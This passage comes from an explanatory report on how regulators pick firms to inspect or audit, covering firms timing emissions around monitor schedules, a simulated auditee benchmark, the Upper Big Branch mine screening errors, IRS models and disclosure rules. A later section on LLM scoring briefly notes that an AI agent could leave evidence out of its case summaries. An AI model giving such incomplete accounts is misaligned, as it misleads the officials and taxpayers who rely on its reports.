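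The Spanish threshold stayed at €6 million throughout the period, and firms could track during the year how close their revenue was to it. OSHA changed its cutoffs and kept its list secret. These differences probably explain much of why firms clustered near the threshold in Spain but not near OSHA's cutoffs.

### Cleaner air on monitoring days

Firms can also respond to the timing of checks. Under the Clean Air Act, some air monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule the EPA publishes. In *Unwatched Pollution*, Zou (2021) used daily satellite data to compare air quality on monitored and unmonitored days. Pollution was about 1.6% higher on unmonitored days, and the gap was about 7% where pollution was close to the legal limit.

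Pollution was about the same on all unmonitored days and fell on monitored days, which is consistent with brief, deliberate cuts in emissions. Cities also issued more air-quality warnings on monitored days, which suggests that local governments helped coordinate the cuts. Local governments have a motive to do this because areas that fail the federal standard may have to adopt costly controls.

The EPA Office of Inspector General (2025) found a similar risk in more recent data. Nearly 36% of the monitoring sites that don't run daily had worse air on average on their off days, according to the news site Oil & Gas Watch. If those days had counted, 18% of the sites with worse air on off days (about 6% of all sites that don't run daily) would have shown their areas failing the standard instead of meeting it. Chance or weather could explain the difference at some sites, and the inspector general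 found no evidence of deliberate manipulation at any particular site.

Local agencies run many air pollution monitors and can also switch them off. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021) developed a test of whether monitors tend to shut down when a local government expects the air to get worse. An inspection agency could similarly test whether a firm's reports tend to be missing for its worst months.

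These studies concern air monitors, but targeting rules for inspections also create predictable gaps. OSHA drops a workplace from its targeting list for 36 months after a comprehensive inspection, so the employer knows that a targeted visit is unlikely in that time. Most employers don't seem to let safety decline, since inspected workplaces had fewer serious injuries on average over the following five years. They may be making lasting fixes, such as installing a missing machine guard. Emissions that a plant can raise and lower from day to day are easier to time around monitoring.

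### A selection model that ran once

The IRS left a gap of this kind in its selection of large partnerships. It ran the Large Partnership Compliance model only once for tax year 2021, and the model left out 2,204 qualifying returns, or 0.8%, that arrived after February 2023. Some partnerships can legally file that late. With an extension, a partnership whose tax year ends on June 30 has until the following March 15, while one that uses the calendar year must file by September 15.

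The IRS omitted these returns because it generally avoids starting an examination with less than a year left before its legal deadline, and its staff needed up to 90 days to review the model's choices. It told TIGTA that it could still select the omitted returns by other means, for example if a partnership had dealings with another partnership already under examination. For large corporations, however, the IRS typically runs its selection models several times.

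TIGTA calls the gap an opportunity for large partnerships to evade a layer of review, but it does not report that any partnership delayed its return or changed its tax year for this purpose.

The model did not analyze 2,204 partnership returns filed after its cutoff. If they resembled the others, leaving them out hardly mattered. The model flagged about 0.6% of the returns it analyzed, and at that rate it would have flagged about 13 of the late ones. The IRS examined 82 returns in all, which implies fewer than one examination among the late returns. This estimate no longer holds once partnerships know about the cutoff, because those with the most to hide would have the strongest reason to file after it. The IRS has agreed to run the selection several times a year.

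### Audit schedules in a simulation

Researchers can rarely change only the schedule of checks in a field study, but they can in a simulation. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a regulated firm that reports a measure of its own performance in each of 12 rounds, and an auditor who compares the report with the truth in some of them. The simulation is based on EU rules for online platforms and AI systems, but the same ways of gaming the audits would also work for a factory that reports its emissions.

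One simulated firm overstates its performance by five percentage points in every round. Another does the same but reports honestly whenever it knows an audit is due. A third overstates by five points and also bases its report on 100 cases instead of 1,000.

Using fewer cases makes an overstated rate harder to detect because the auditor has to allow for chance. When the reported rate is 50%, the allowance is 1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ number of cases). That is 3.1 percentage points for 1,000 cases and 9.8 for 100, so an overstatement of five points exceeds the allowance in the larger sample but falls within it in the smaller one.

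| Audit policy | Overstates every round | Overstates only between known audits | Overstates using few cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published dates | Caught at the first audit | Never caught | Never caught |
| Random dates kept private | Caught in every run | Has to guess the dates, and is caught in every run | Not tested |
| Published dates, with a minimum number of cases | Caught at the first audit | Never caught | Caught at the first audit |
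| Published dates, with more audits after a suspicious result | Caught at the first audit | Never caught | Audited more often, but never formally caught |

Random dates help only if the auditor keeps them secret. When Burnat and Davidson drew the dates at random and then published them, the schedule-aware firm escaped detection as easily as before. An agency can announce that it uses a lottery, and even publish the odds, as long as it keeps the dates themselves secret. Extra audits after a suspicious result don't catch a firm that never looks suspicious on audit days. Requiring a minimum number of cases would also flag an honest firm that is small.

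The simulation can't show how common these tricks are. Burnat and Davidson scripted the firms' behavior, chose settings that would trigger each trick, and did not fit the simulation to data from real companies. The simulated firms also pay no penalties, so they have no reason to stop when the auditor catches them.

### Secrecy, random visits and outside data

No published study appears to have measured how much firms game a machine-learned inspection score in the field, but that isn't evidence that they leave such scores alone. The closest case is Italy's scheme, which sets its threshold with a statistical model of past declarations. That model is a weighted sum that every firm can run on its own computer, whereas firms don't see their scores in the EPA's random forest or know what would lower them.

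An agency could look for gaming by checking whether an input still predicts what inspectors find at randomly chosen firms. In an invented example, before a model goes into use, inspectors find serious violations at 40% of plants that report many injuries and 10% of plants that report few. Three years later, the first rate is still 40% but the second has risen to 25%. Either plants that report few injuries have become more dangerous, or dangerous plants have started underreporting injuries. The agency should put less weight on reported injuries in both cases, and it could compare injury logs with medical claims to find out which explanation is right.

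Secrecy is the easiest defense against gaming. Evidence from OSHA suggests that it works when the cutoff also changes, but secrets tend to leak over time. The IRS has kept its DIF formula confidential for decades, yet Santoro and Fiorio note that many tax professionals claim to have recognized its main features. Secrecy also weakens deterrence, because firms can't fix what raises their scores if they don't know what it is. It makes the scoring harder for outsiders to check, and the law may limit what an agency can withhold.

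An agency can publish only part of its scoring rule. It could announce that unguarded machines and unfixed violations raise a plant's score, since the easiest response is to fix them. It could withhold the cutoffs and the exact weight on self-reported figures, because a firm that knew those could work out how many injuries to leave out of its reports.

Random visits are useful even when they deter little, because they reach firms that have gamed their way to a low score and that a visit list based on the score would miss. To catch these firms, the random selection has to include firms with excellent records, because successful fraud makes a firm's record look excellent.

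Regulators can use outside data in place of what firms report about themselves. For example, according to ISHN, a safety trade magazine, researchers measured the effect of California's random workplace inspections with workers' compensation claims and other records independent of the logs that OSHA requires, because those logs tend to become more complete after an inspection. A US Department of Labor review of research on inspections also prefers compensation records to employers' survey answers because the records may capture actual injury rates better.

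Compensation records have their own bias, because an employer's insurance premiums can rise with the number of claims. Third-party records are also incomplete. In Senegal, they covered only a minority of taxpayers.

Records of a firm's sales are most reliable when someone else benefits from keeping them. A business that buys supplies keeps the invoice so that it can deduct the cost, which means the buyer also has a record of the seller's revenue. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez found that Spanish firms were most likely to stay below the €6 million revenue threshold for closer monitoring in industries that sell mainly to other businesses, such as heavy manufacturing and wholesaling. Closer monitoring is a bigger threat to those firms than to restaurants and shops, whose customers rarely keep receipts.

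## Whether outsiders can check the scores

Suppose that the manager of Harlow Castings, the invented foundry, thinks a mistake put the firm on the inspection list, while the union at a nearby shop wonders why no inspector ever goes there. To find out whether either is right, somebody outside the agency would have to reconstruct how the targeting rule treated both firms. That takes five things:

- The rule in force on the day the agency made its list, including the weights, cutoffs and program code.
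- The inputs, meaning each firm's records as they stood that day.
- A log of scores and overrides, with each firm's rank, the firms that staff added or removed, and the reasons.
- Inspection results for a comparison group, such as firms that staff or a lottery chose.
- The spread of inspections across regions, industries and firm sizes, including the firms that nobody visited.

The rule, the inputs and the log show whether the agency followed its own procedure. The comparison group shows whether the procedure works, and the spread shows whom it reaches. Here is what different outsiders can usually get from a US agency:

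| | Inspectors general and GAO | Courts | An inspected firm | The public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule in force | Yes, if the agency saved it | A description of the plan | Usually only the factors | Usually only the factors |
| Inputs | Yes, if the agency saved them | Those in the agency's court papers | Its own reports and inspection record | Some inspection records |
| Scores and overrides | Yes, if the agency logged them | Evidence that the plan picked this firm | Rarely | No |
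| Comparison group | Only if the agency made one | Rarely | Only from published studies | Only from published studies |
| Spread of inspections | Yes | Rarely | Partly, from published inspection records | Partly, from published inspection records |

Inspectors general, the independent auditors inside federal departments, have the best access, but even they can check only what the agency has kept.

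### A mine that dropped off the list

On April 5, 2010, an explosion killed 29 miners at the Upper Big Branch mine in West Virginia. Since 2007 the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), the Labor Department agency that inspects mines, had used a computer program to look for mines with a "pattern of violations". The program determined which operators got a warning letter and a full inspection on a deadline, and might then face much tougher enforcement. It did not affect routine visits.

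A week after the explosion, MSHA discovered that the program had wrongly skipped Upper Big Branch. It had failed to count citations that an operator had neither paid nor contested after a first demand letter, and the mine had eight of them. With those included, the mine would have qualified for further review in October 2009, according to the Department of Labor's *Statement of US Secretary of Labor Hilda L. Solis* (2010).

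The department also said that the error had no effect on the disaster. A mine that got a warning letter had 90 days to cut its serious violations by 30% or to get below the average for similar mines. Upper Big Branch cut its own by nearly 65% in the last three months of 2009, so it would have escaped the tougher enforcement anyway. The department may be right about the mine's legal status, but the drop in violations doesn't show that the mine had become safe. The count includes only violations that inspectors record, and MSHA's inspectors had overlooked deficiencies in the operator's program for cleaning up coal dust.

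The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General's *In 32 Years MSHA Has Never Successfully Exercised Its Pattern of Violations* (2010) describes three errors in the program that the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) used to screen mines. The program consisted of dozens of database queries that fed a spreadsheet. Some queries could count vacated citations, which had no legal force. Others could charge a mine's current owner with the previous owner's violations. In the spreadsheet for metal and other non-coal mines, one formula added up the wrong type of order.

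To see whether the errors mattered, the auditors ran the original program and a corrected one on the same copy of MSHA's data from May 2010. The original listed 17 mines and the corrected one listed 21. Among coal mines, the original missed five of the 16 that belonged on the list and included one that didn't.

The auditors could not tell whether the errors had changed any of the five lists MSHA had used. MSHA updated its database every night and kept no old copies, so nobody could rerun the program on the data from 2007 to 2009. It had also lost the spreadsheet behind the first list.

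The rule itself was also uncertain. To qualify for the first list, a mine needed at least two serious enforcement orders in the latest 12 months, but for later lists the two orders could fall anywhere in a 24-month period. MSHA officials had not noticed the change and could not explain it. MSHA also told the public that an underground mine qualified with "at least" 20 serious citations, while its computer program required more than 20. MSHA told the auditors that the published version was wrong. A union that counted exactly 20 citations at a mine would have expected to see it on the list.

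Managers then shortened the lists. The program named 89 mines over its five runs, and MSHA sent letters to 68. Ten of the 21 dropped mines were coal mines left out because of a cap. For one list, managers told each district to choose no more than one mine per field office and three in total, because monitoring a mine took so much staff time. The inspector general called the limits inappropriate, since a mine's hazards don't depend on how many other mines nearby are dangerous.

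An auditor who checked only the quality of the data would have missed the faults, which lay in the program, the caps and the way MSHA had chosen its criteria. The inspector general's team traced a random sample of records back to their sources and found no significant problems. Three officials had tried different combinations of criteria until they got a list of mines they thought they could defend, and they kept no records of the process.

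Even a perfect program might have changed little. District managers recommended tougher enforcement for nine of the 68 mines that got letters, but MSHA did not carry it out at any of them.

### What auditors found at the IRS

The main gap at the IRS is the lack of a comparison group. The Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA) found in May 2025 that the agency can't show that its new models work better than the methods they replaced. The IRS tested the models before using them but had no plan to keep comparing them afterward, as tax law and taxpayers' habits change. TIGTA recommended a measurement plan, and the IRS agreed, subject to staffing and new Treasury guidance.

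The IRS spent $3.9 million on two contracts to develop and manage the Line Anomaly Recommender, its model for mid-sized corporations, but doesn't separately track the results of audits of returns the model selects. Recording how each return was selected would help, but comparing those audits with others still wouldn't be fair, because the IRS uses this model to find returns for new examiners. If the audits produced less tax, the reason might be the examiners' inexperience rather than the model. The IRS could check this by giving each new examiner some returns from the model and some from the older method, without saying which is which.

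Outsiders who check scores against audit results also need those results to be accurate. The IRS estimates that its examiners miss nearly half of what individuals underreport. For tax years 2014 to 2016, the estimated gap was $145 billion before the agency adjusted for missed income and $278 billion after, according to GAO. IRS officials say the adjustment is hard to validate because they cannot audit the same taxpayer twice. In a pilot, two groups of examiners reviewed the same returns from people with incomes above $30 million and generally identified different issues. If examiners find some kinds of evasion more easily than others, a comparison based on audit results will favor the selection method that picks more of the easily found kinds.

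GAO also examined the documentation for the AI models that help select the IRS's research audits, which supply its unbiased labels. No set of documents contained all the information an analyst would need to run or update the models. One document, for example, instructs analysts to split the data before running the models but doesn't specify how. Others list design options without recording which one the IRS chose. Several key documents were still drafts, and some contradicted each other.

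These gaps become more serious when the people who remember how to split the data leave, because their successors may unknowingly produce a different sample from the same returns.

The broadest public record of government AI is the inventory that federal agencies must publish each year, but it contains little information about the IRS's tools. GAO reported in March 2026 that the agency's internal inventory had 126 active uses of AI in June 2025, up from 10 in its 2022 list. Of these, 65 were sensitive or exempt research projects that the public version can leave out. More than a quarter of the 126 entries did not explain how the tool would benefit the agency. The inventory also omitted several AI tools that IRS officials said contractors provided to help build criminal cases. A tool for spotting employees who might be a security threat did not appear in the inventory until two and a half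 years after work on it began.

TXCPA's *IRS Use of Artificial Intelligence and Data Analytics to Modernize Operations* (2026), an article for Texas accountants, accepts that the IRS must be vague to avoid giving taxpayers "a map to the audit minefield". But it argues that the agency should do better, and complains that an earlier public list of AI uses had disappeared. The Treasury published a new inventory soon afterwards with 61 IRS uses. FedScoop's *IRS ramps up AI use amid staff cuts, Treasury inventory shows* reports that a search of the inventory for "enforcement" returned nothing. That search would have missed an entry that used the word "examination" instead, but the result shows how hard it is for a newcomer to find the audit models.

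### What a judge will examine

American courts have reviewed inspection plans mostly in disputes over warrants. The leading case is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Marshall v. Barlow's, Inc.* (1978), in which an Idaho business refused to admit an OSHA inspector who had no warrant. The Court ruled for the business, objecting that warrantless inspections gave officials, especially those in the field, "almost unbridled discretion" over when and whom to search (quoted in Ballotpedia's *Marshall v. Barlow's*).

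To get a warrant, OSHA has to show only that the workplace meets reasonable legislative or administrative standards for an inspection, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's summary. It doesn't need evidence of a violation. *Supreme Court Invalidates Warrantless Entry Under OSHA* (2011) explains that a plan with specific, neutral criteria is enough. A risk score can satisfy this test because the agency applies the same formula to every firm, and a lottery can too. A manager's hunch can't, so if staff moved Harlow up from 240th place because they disliked its owner, the agency would need some other ground for a warrant, such as a worker's complaint.

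Checking that a score is neutral protects firms from arbitrary choices, but it is a weak test of the score's accuracy. England's hospital score failed even though its formula was about as neutral as a formula can be.

Few plans reach a judge. The Supreme Court expected most businesses to let inspectors in without a warrant, and an employer who wants to contest the plan has to refuse entry first. Even then, the judge may see little more than a description of the plan. A Department of Justice brief to the Court describes a case in which employers wanted to investigate how OSHA had drawn up its plan. The lower court refused to allow this because such a "broad-based inquiry" would "invite misuse of the warrant process". Judge Tuttle dissented, arguing that a "mere surface examination" might not reveal whether the agency had developed and run the plan neutrally, and that the court should be able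 to examine the facts behind it.

The mine program supports Tuttle's view. It appeared to apply the same numerical criteria to every mine, but the errors were in the queries and the caps were in letters to district managers.

An agency's decision not to inspect a firm is even harder to challenge in court. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that judges generally can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law in a particular case. The union at the shop near Harlow therefore has little chance of challenging the ranking in court. Its best option is to file a complaint with the agency, because a complaint may trigger an inspection regardless of the score.

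Under section 6103 of the Internal Revenue Code, no other law can force the IRS to disclose its standards for selecting returns to audit, or the data behind them, if the Treasury secretary determines that disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. Other agencies can withhold law enforcement guidelines under an exemption in the Freedom of Information Act if releasing them might help people break the law.

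Courts have not yet settled the legal questions raised by models trained on past inspections. Lawyers at Bergeson & Campbell ask how the EPA will document a model's effect on inspection priorities in its official records, and whether firms will be able to understand or reproduce the result. National Law Review predicts legal challenges over whether AI-assisted decisions meet the requirement that agencies explain their reasoning, and whether having a person approve the output counts as real oversight. If an inspection file doesn't record the score or who changed the list, a judge cannot review how the firm was chosen.

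### Which scores count as "high-impact"

The White House budget office, OMB, sets the rules for how federal agencies use AI, currently in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), also known as M-25-21. The strictest rules apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on such things as civil rights, privacy, health and safety.

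An agency must test high-impact AI before using it, monitor it afterwards, train the staff who use it, provide human oversight, and offer appeals where appropriate. It must also write an impact assessment that covers the expected benefit compared with its existing process. For a targeting model, that is close to the comparison TIGTA could not find at the IRS. Someone in the agency who had no part in building the system must review the assessment, but OMB doesn't require the agency to publish it.

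Each agency decides which of its AI systems count as high-impact. In its AI policy of February 10 (IRS 2026), the IRS presumes that AI is high-impact if it "informs or influences" whether a taxpayer is audited or which parts of a return the audit covers. This seems to include the partnership and corporate models and the one that marks three items on each individual return.

An IRS official can still decide that a particular model is not high-impact, but must justify this in writing, and a board of senior officials makes the final decision. The official could argue that a model isn't the "principal basis" for an audit because specialists read the returns before choosing. OMB says a system can be high-impact with or without human oversight, but the official could accept this and still claim that the specialists' reading influences the choice more than the score does.

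Agencies had until April 3, 2026, to document that their high-impact systems met the requirements or stop using them. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reported that when the EPA updated its inventory a few days later, its one deployed high-impact system, the hazardous-waste model, still didn't meet them all. The EPA said it was still checking its systems and would take any corrective action needed. The hazardous-waste model has the best published field test of any targeting model but still missed the deadline, which suggests that measuring a model's accuracy and completing its safeguards are separate tasks.

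The Labor Department, which includes OSHA, lists only one high-impact system, a tool that removes personal information from documents. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes the FDA, had not posted an update at the time of FedScoop's report.

OSHA's main targeting program would not count as AI, because it uses a cutoff and a lottery, and OMB excludes systems that follow only rules written by people. The FDA's weighted sum is probably excluded too, since experts set the weights. MSHA's screening program, which missed Upper Big Branch, was also a set of hand-written rules, so the federal safeguards for AI would not have applied to it. Those safeguards include testing before use and regular monitoring, which might have caught the program's errors.

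Changes to these records are also hard to trace. The EPA released its 2025 inventory on February 10, 2026. By May, EPA's *Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* offered a spreadsheet dated May 4 and a copy in another format dated April 7, but not the February original. Between versions, the agency reclassified a records-management system from high-impact to not high-impact. National Taxpayers Union's *Keeping Humans in the Loop* proposes that the Treasury publish its inventory with a visible edit history. This would also help at the EPA, where only people who saved a copy of the February version can check what it said.

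### Europe and Britain

The European Union's rules on tax audits differ from the IRS policy. Its AI Act requires record-keeping and technical documentation, among other things, for a list of high-risk uses, including some in law enforcement. Under the Act's preamble, systems intended for administrative proceedings by tax and customs authorities should not count as high-risk law enforcement systems. The list mostly covers decisions about individual people and does not include choosing which firms to inspect for safety or pollution. A European agency could therefore use a model like the EPA's without the documentation that the Act requires for, say, a system that screens job applicants.

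In Britain, central government departments must publish a record, in a standard format, of algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions affecting the public. One record covers a Food Standards Agency model that predicts which food businesses are likely to have poor hygiene, so that local councils can inspect those first. A restaurant owner can learn from the record that the model exists and roughly what goes into it, but not what score the restaurant received. Departments can also withhold details that would hamper law enforcement.

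### Publishing results without the recipe

Agencies keep scores secret so that firms can't game them, and evidence from Italy and Spain shows that this is a real risk. But much of the information outsiders need to check the scores would do little to help a firm cheat.

| What the agency could publish | What a checker learns | What a firm could exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Names of the factors | Whether they are lawful and sensible | Little, unless the firm reports the facts itself |
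| Exact weights and cutoffs | Whether the agency calculated scores correctly | How many injuries or sales to leave out |
| Hit rates for scored, staff-picked and random inspections | Whether the score beats the alternatives | Almost nothing |
| Number of overrides, and what inspectors found | Whether staff improve the list | Almost nothing |
| Inspections by region and industry | Who gets inspected and who doesn't | Its own odds, if the groups are small |

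Suppose Harlow's agency publishes one year's results for its 200 inspections. Inspectors found severe violations at 56 of 160 firms chosen by score (35%), five of 20 that staff added (25%) and three of 20 chosen by lottery (15%). Results like these would not help Harlow lower its score, but they would let a reader who knows nothing about the weights see that the score probably beats random selection. With only 20 random inspections, however, the true rate among all firms could be from about 3% to 38%. If the agency pools five years of results and finds 15 violators in 100 random inspections, the range narrows to about 9% to 24%, and the score's advantage is clear.

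The distribution of inspections across industries is harder to publish safely. If the agency reports that it visited two of 400 plastics plants in a year, every owner learns that the chance of a visit is about 0.5%. But the same figure would alert workers that inspectors are neglecting their plants. The agency could combine small industries into larger groups, or publish the detailed figures a few years late, once it has changed its rule for choosing firms.

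An agency that calculates its own hit rates could get them wrong, as MSHA did with its lists. An inspector general can check the figures against the full records if the agency saves a copy of the program, the data and the final list each time it chooses firms. The agency could also publish a digital fingerprint of the copy, a short code calculated from the files that changes if anyone edits them, so that it can later prove nobody altered the copy. Publishing the code would not reveal the weights. The fingerprint works best for a fixed formula and would prove less about a language model that can score the same file differently on two occasions.

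Agencies can also let researchers see confidential records and publish only the results. Researchers used OSHA's lists for 2001 to 2010 to produce the best available estimates of how many injuries inspections prevent, but employers couldn't use the study to predict whether they would be on the next list.

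## What changes when a language model does the scoring

A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text and can read documents and answer in words or numbers. It can therefore base a risk score on an inspector's report or a worker's complaint, which a formula can't use. Unlike the formulas and trained models described so far, it can also give a different score each time an agency runs it on the same records. US agencies have begun using LLMs in inspection and audit work, but their public statements don't show that they use LLMs to assign risk scores.

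### What the FDA has said about Elsa

In June 2025 the FDA launched Elsa, an LLM-based tool that helps its staff read, write and summarize. The FDA said it was already using Elsa to "identify high-priority inspection targets". Marty Makary, then the commissioner, said AI was helping inspectors find "high-yield" targets, according to RAPS, an association for regulatory affairs professionals.

This could mean that an employee asks Elsa to summarize a plant's last three inspection reports, then decides for themselves whether to send anyone. It could mean that Elsa writes a database query that lists plants with recent recalls, or that it reads every plant's file and rates each one. Only the last would be scoring by an LLM, and the FDA didn't say which it meant. The agency's published method for choosing which drug plants to inspect routinely is still the weighted sum, with weights set by experts.

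In May 2026 the FDA released Elsa 4.0 and HALO, a platform that merges more than 40 data systems. The FDA has begun connecting the two so that staff can query the merged data directly instead of uploading documents to Elsa for each conversation. Elsa 4.0 can also analyze numbers, convert scanned pages into searchable text and run custom agents, which are LLM programs that carry out several steps on their own. The FDA described the merged systems as holding applications and submissions, and did not mention inspection records. Medmarc's *FDA Unveils Upgrades for the Agency's Elsa AI Agent* points out that the announcement doesn't explain how either tool will help manage inspections.

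FDA officials discussed the tools at a conference the next day. Steven Musser, a senior official in the food program, said an inspection driven entirely by AI remains theoretical, according to *Report From FDLI Annual Meeting* (Turow, 2026), a law firm's note to its clients. He doubted that an inspector could absorb AI output in the middle of a visit, according to *FDA officials discuss new AI tool HALO, other applications of AI* (Eglovitch, 2026). He thought AI was better suited to spotting odd patterns in imports and food adulterated for profit, and the agency is piloting such a tool for shrimp. Neither Turow nor Eglovitch describes the shrimp tool, or the AI that picked low-risk sites for the FDA's one-day visits, as an LLM.

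The FDA's plans may also change. Makary has left, and Bilodeau (2026) reports in *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?* that turnover among the agency's leaders has made the pace of its AI strategy uncertain.

### Palantir's pilot at the IRS

The IRS has a similar gap between reports and evidence. In 2025 it paid the software company Palantir $1.8 million to improve the Selection and Analytic Platform (SNAP), a tool that identifies the "highest-value" cases for audits, tax collection and criminal investigation. *AI's potential to increase IRS audits raises expectations and fears* (2026), a post on the tax blog Don't Mess With Taxes, summarizes a Wired report based on documents the magazine obtained through a public records request. In the documents, the IRS complained that it chose cases using more than 100 business systems and 700 methods built up over decades. SNAP was still a pilot.

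Does SNAP use an LLM? The available accounts don't establish that it does:

- The IRS (2023) described SNAP in a privacy assessment as a platform on which staff search tax data by hand. It said that SNAP used neither supervised nor unsupervised learning. This was before the pilot.
- HigherGov, a database of federal contracts, lists a six-month Palantir order from January 2025 for a "case selection pilot" worth up to $1.8 million. This is probably the order that Wired described. The listing doesn't give the type of model.
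- Fawbush, in *IRS Seeking Increased Use of Palantir's AI and Data Tools*, calls SNAP an AI tool, limited to data the IRS already holds, that would probably run alongside the DIF score.
- Da Costa, in *Palantir's AI Might Be Deciding If Your Taxes Get Audited*, writes that SNAP analyzes unstructured data, meaning text and other records that don't fit into columns.

An LLM would be a natural tool for reading unstructured files, but older software can also search text for names and phrases. The pilot differs from the Palantir platform described in The Intercept (2026), which IRS criminal investigators have used since 2018 to combine federal databases.

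Palantir's work on case selection has continued. HigherGov lists a September 2025 IRS order for up to $13.3 million of Palantir software for a "compliance hub" where the agency can create analytic models, and a March 2026 order, worth up to $2.25 million, for "fraud detection & compliance analytics" for SNAP.

In FedScoop's *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases* (2026), Jim Clifford, who runs the IRS office that checks returns for fraud, explains that machine-learning models flag unusual returns and the agency compares those with other data. In another pilot, an AI agent would then read the taxpayer's reply, summarize it, "build a case" and hand it to an employee to decide. The agent would therefore start work after other models had flagged the return.

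### Four ways to use an LLM

If an agency did want an LLM to help score firms, it could arrange the work in at least four ways. The example here is Harlow Castings, the invented foundry, whose file includes an inspector's note: "Guard missing on press 3 again. Operator says it slows the line."

In extraction, the LLM answers fixed questions about each document, such as "Does the report describe a hazard that an earlier inspection also found?" For Harlow the answer is yes. An ordinary model, such as a random forest, then uses that answer as one more variable.

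Staff can check an LLM's answers against the documents, but they have to look at which answers were wrong as well as how many. Suppose they read 300 reports chosen at random and find that the LLM correctly judged whether the report described a repeated hazard in 285 cases, or 95%. If only 30 of the reports described one, all 15 errors could be among those 30, and the LLM would have missed half of the cases the agency cares about.

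In direct scoring, the LLM reads Harlow's whole file and returns a number, such as 0.62. A checker can compare many scores with later inspection results, repeat the scoring, or change one fact in the file to see how much the score changes, but can't trace the calculation as they could with a weighted sum.

**Pairwise comparison.** The LLM reads two files and picks the firm more likely to have a severe violation. This avoids asking for a number, but the agency needs many comparisons. Harlow's agency oversees 4,000 firms, which form almost eight million pairs. If it compared each firm with 20 others chosen at random, it would need 40,000 comparisons, and could rank firms by the share they won. A more careful method, the Bradley–Terry model, gives each firm a strength and assumes that

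chance that A beats B = A's strength ÷ (A's strength + B's strength)

After the language model compares firms in pairs, a ranking method finds the risk scores that best fit the results, so being judged riskier than a high-scoring firm raises a firm's score more. A checker can present the same pair in reverse order, which shouldn't change the answer, and look for cycles in which A is judged riskier than B, B riskier than C, and C riskier than A. But even a consistent ranking doesn't show whether the top firm has a 90% chance of a violation or a 9% chance.

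An LLM agent decides which databases to query, runs the queries and writes up a case. For Harlow, it might look up injuries, then complaints, then the owner's other companies. Anyone checking the case needs a log of every query and result. Turow reports that the FDA connects its models to data through a standard called the Model Context Protocol, which lets the agency keep an audit trail.

Even with a full log, an agent can omit evidence. If it searches the owner's other companies when scoring Harlow but not when scoring a competitor, the two scores rest on different evidence. The IRS agent could similarly leave out of its summary a receipt that explained the unusual figure, and the employee might never open the original letter. Contestability (2026), a publication on challenging automated decisions, examines what the IRS must keep so that a taxpayer can find out what was left out.

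| Arrangement | What the LLM produces | What a checker can test | What stays hard to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction | Answers to fixed questions | Each answer against its document | Facts that nobody thought to ask about |
| Direct scoring | A score | Scores against inspection results | Which facts produced the score |
| Pairwise comparison | A winner for each pair | Reversed pairs and circles | How likely a violation is |
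| Agent | Queries, findings and perhaps a score | The log of steps | Records the agent never looked up |

### Records that formulas can't use

An agency might accept these difficulties because much of its information is text. An inspector may record an unguarded machine as one violation code but write in the notes that the manager laughed at it. Complaints arrive as emails and voicemails. Most of the drug plants in the FDA's catalog are outside the United States, so some of their records are probably in languages the agency's staff can't read.

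Extraction can turn this material into variables. In the invented decision tree, 60 of the 200 hazardous-waste sites in one group (30%) had severe violations. Suppose an LLM reads the earlier inspection reports and finds 80 sites whose reports describe a hazard that the company had promised to fix and didn't. If 40 of those 80 sites had a severe violation this time, their rate is 50%, compared with 17% (20 of 120) for the rest. An agency that could inspect only 80 sites in this group would expect to find severe violations at 40 if it chose these sites, instead of 24 if it chose at random.

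The gain could be largest where records are worst, as in Senegal, where few past audit results were in digital form. An LLM that could read scanned audit reports might supply some of the information the score there lacked, though not what inspectors never wrote down. Reading also takes staff time. According to Turow, FDA officials estimated that reviewers used to spend about half their time gathering information from guidance, submissions and past decisions.

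Inspection reports are biased by who writes them. Inspectors who write long reports mention more hazards, and Chicago's restaurant data showed how much findings depend on the inspector. A model given the number of hazards mentioned in each report could learn which inspector wrote it.

### Whether 0.62 means 62%

Scores are calibrated if, for example, inspectors find severe violations at about 30% of the firms that score 0.30. A model trained on an agency's inspections reflects that agency's violation rate, at least for the kinds of firms it inspects. An LLM that reads one file at a time has only a rough estimate, from its training text, of how often foundries break rules. That estimate doesn't reflect whether this agency finds severe violations on 5% of visits or 40%, unless the agency includes the figure in the LLM's instructions.

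Suppose an agency inspects 240 firms that an LLM has scored:

| LLM's score | Firms inspected | Severe violations found | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| 0.60 | 100 | 40 | 40% |
| 0.20 | 100 | 15 | 15% |

The scores rank the firms correctly, since firms with higher scores had more violations. An agency that only wants to inspect the highest-scoring firms could use these scores as they are.

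The errors matter once the agency considers harm as well as probability. Suppose that finding and fixing a violation would prevent 2 injuries at a plant scored 0.90 and 2.5 at a plant scored 0.60. Using the LLM's scores, the agency would expect to prevent more injuries by inspecting the first plant, 1.8 (0.90 × 2) against 1.5 (0.60 × 2.5). At the actual violation rates of 0.45 and 0.40, it would prevent more by inspecting the second, 1.0 against 0.9.

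The agency can correct this by replacing each score with the actual rate from the table, so that 0.90 becomes 0.45. This requires inspection results for each version of the LLM it uses. Those results come only from inspected firms, so the correction has the same selective labels problem as any trained model. An agency that wants reliable probabilities therefore needs labels even if it uses an LLM, although avoiding that need might seem to be the main reason to use one.

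An LLM would not necessarily rank firms better than an ordinary model. The ordinary model has an advantage on records already in columns, such as injury counts and past violations, because it has learned from thousands of the agency's own results. If an LLM has an advantage, it should come from text. The FDA's announcements report no comparison of the two models' rankings.

### The same file, scored twice

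At the 2026 conference, Musser warned that AI outputs can vary from one query to the next. One reason is that an LLM usually picks each word partly at random from the likely candidates. This variation can change which firms an agency inspects.

Suppose two firms have true scores of 0.62 and 0.60, meaning the averages the LLM would give over many runs. Each single score varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.05, so about two-thirds of runs fall within 0.05 of it. The gap between the two scores then averages 0.02 and has a standard deviation of

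√(0.05² + 0.05²) ≈ 0.071

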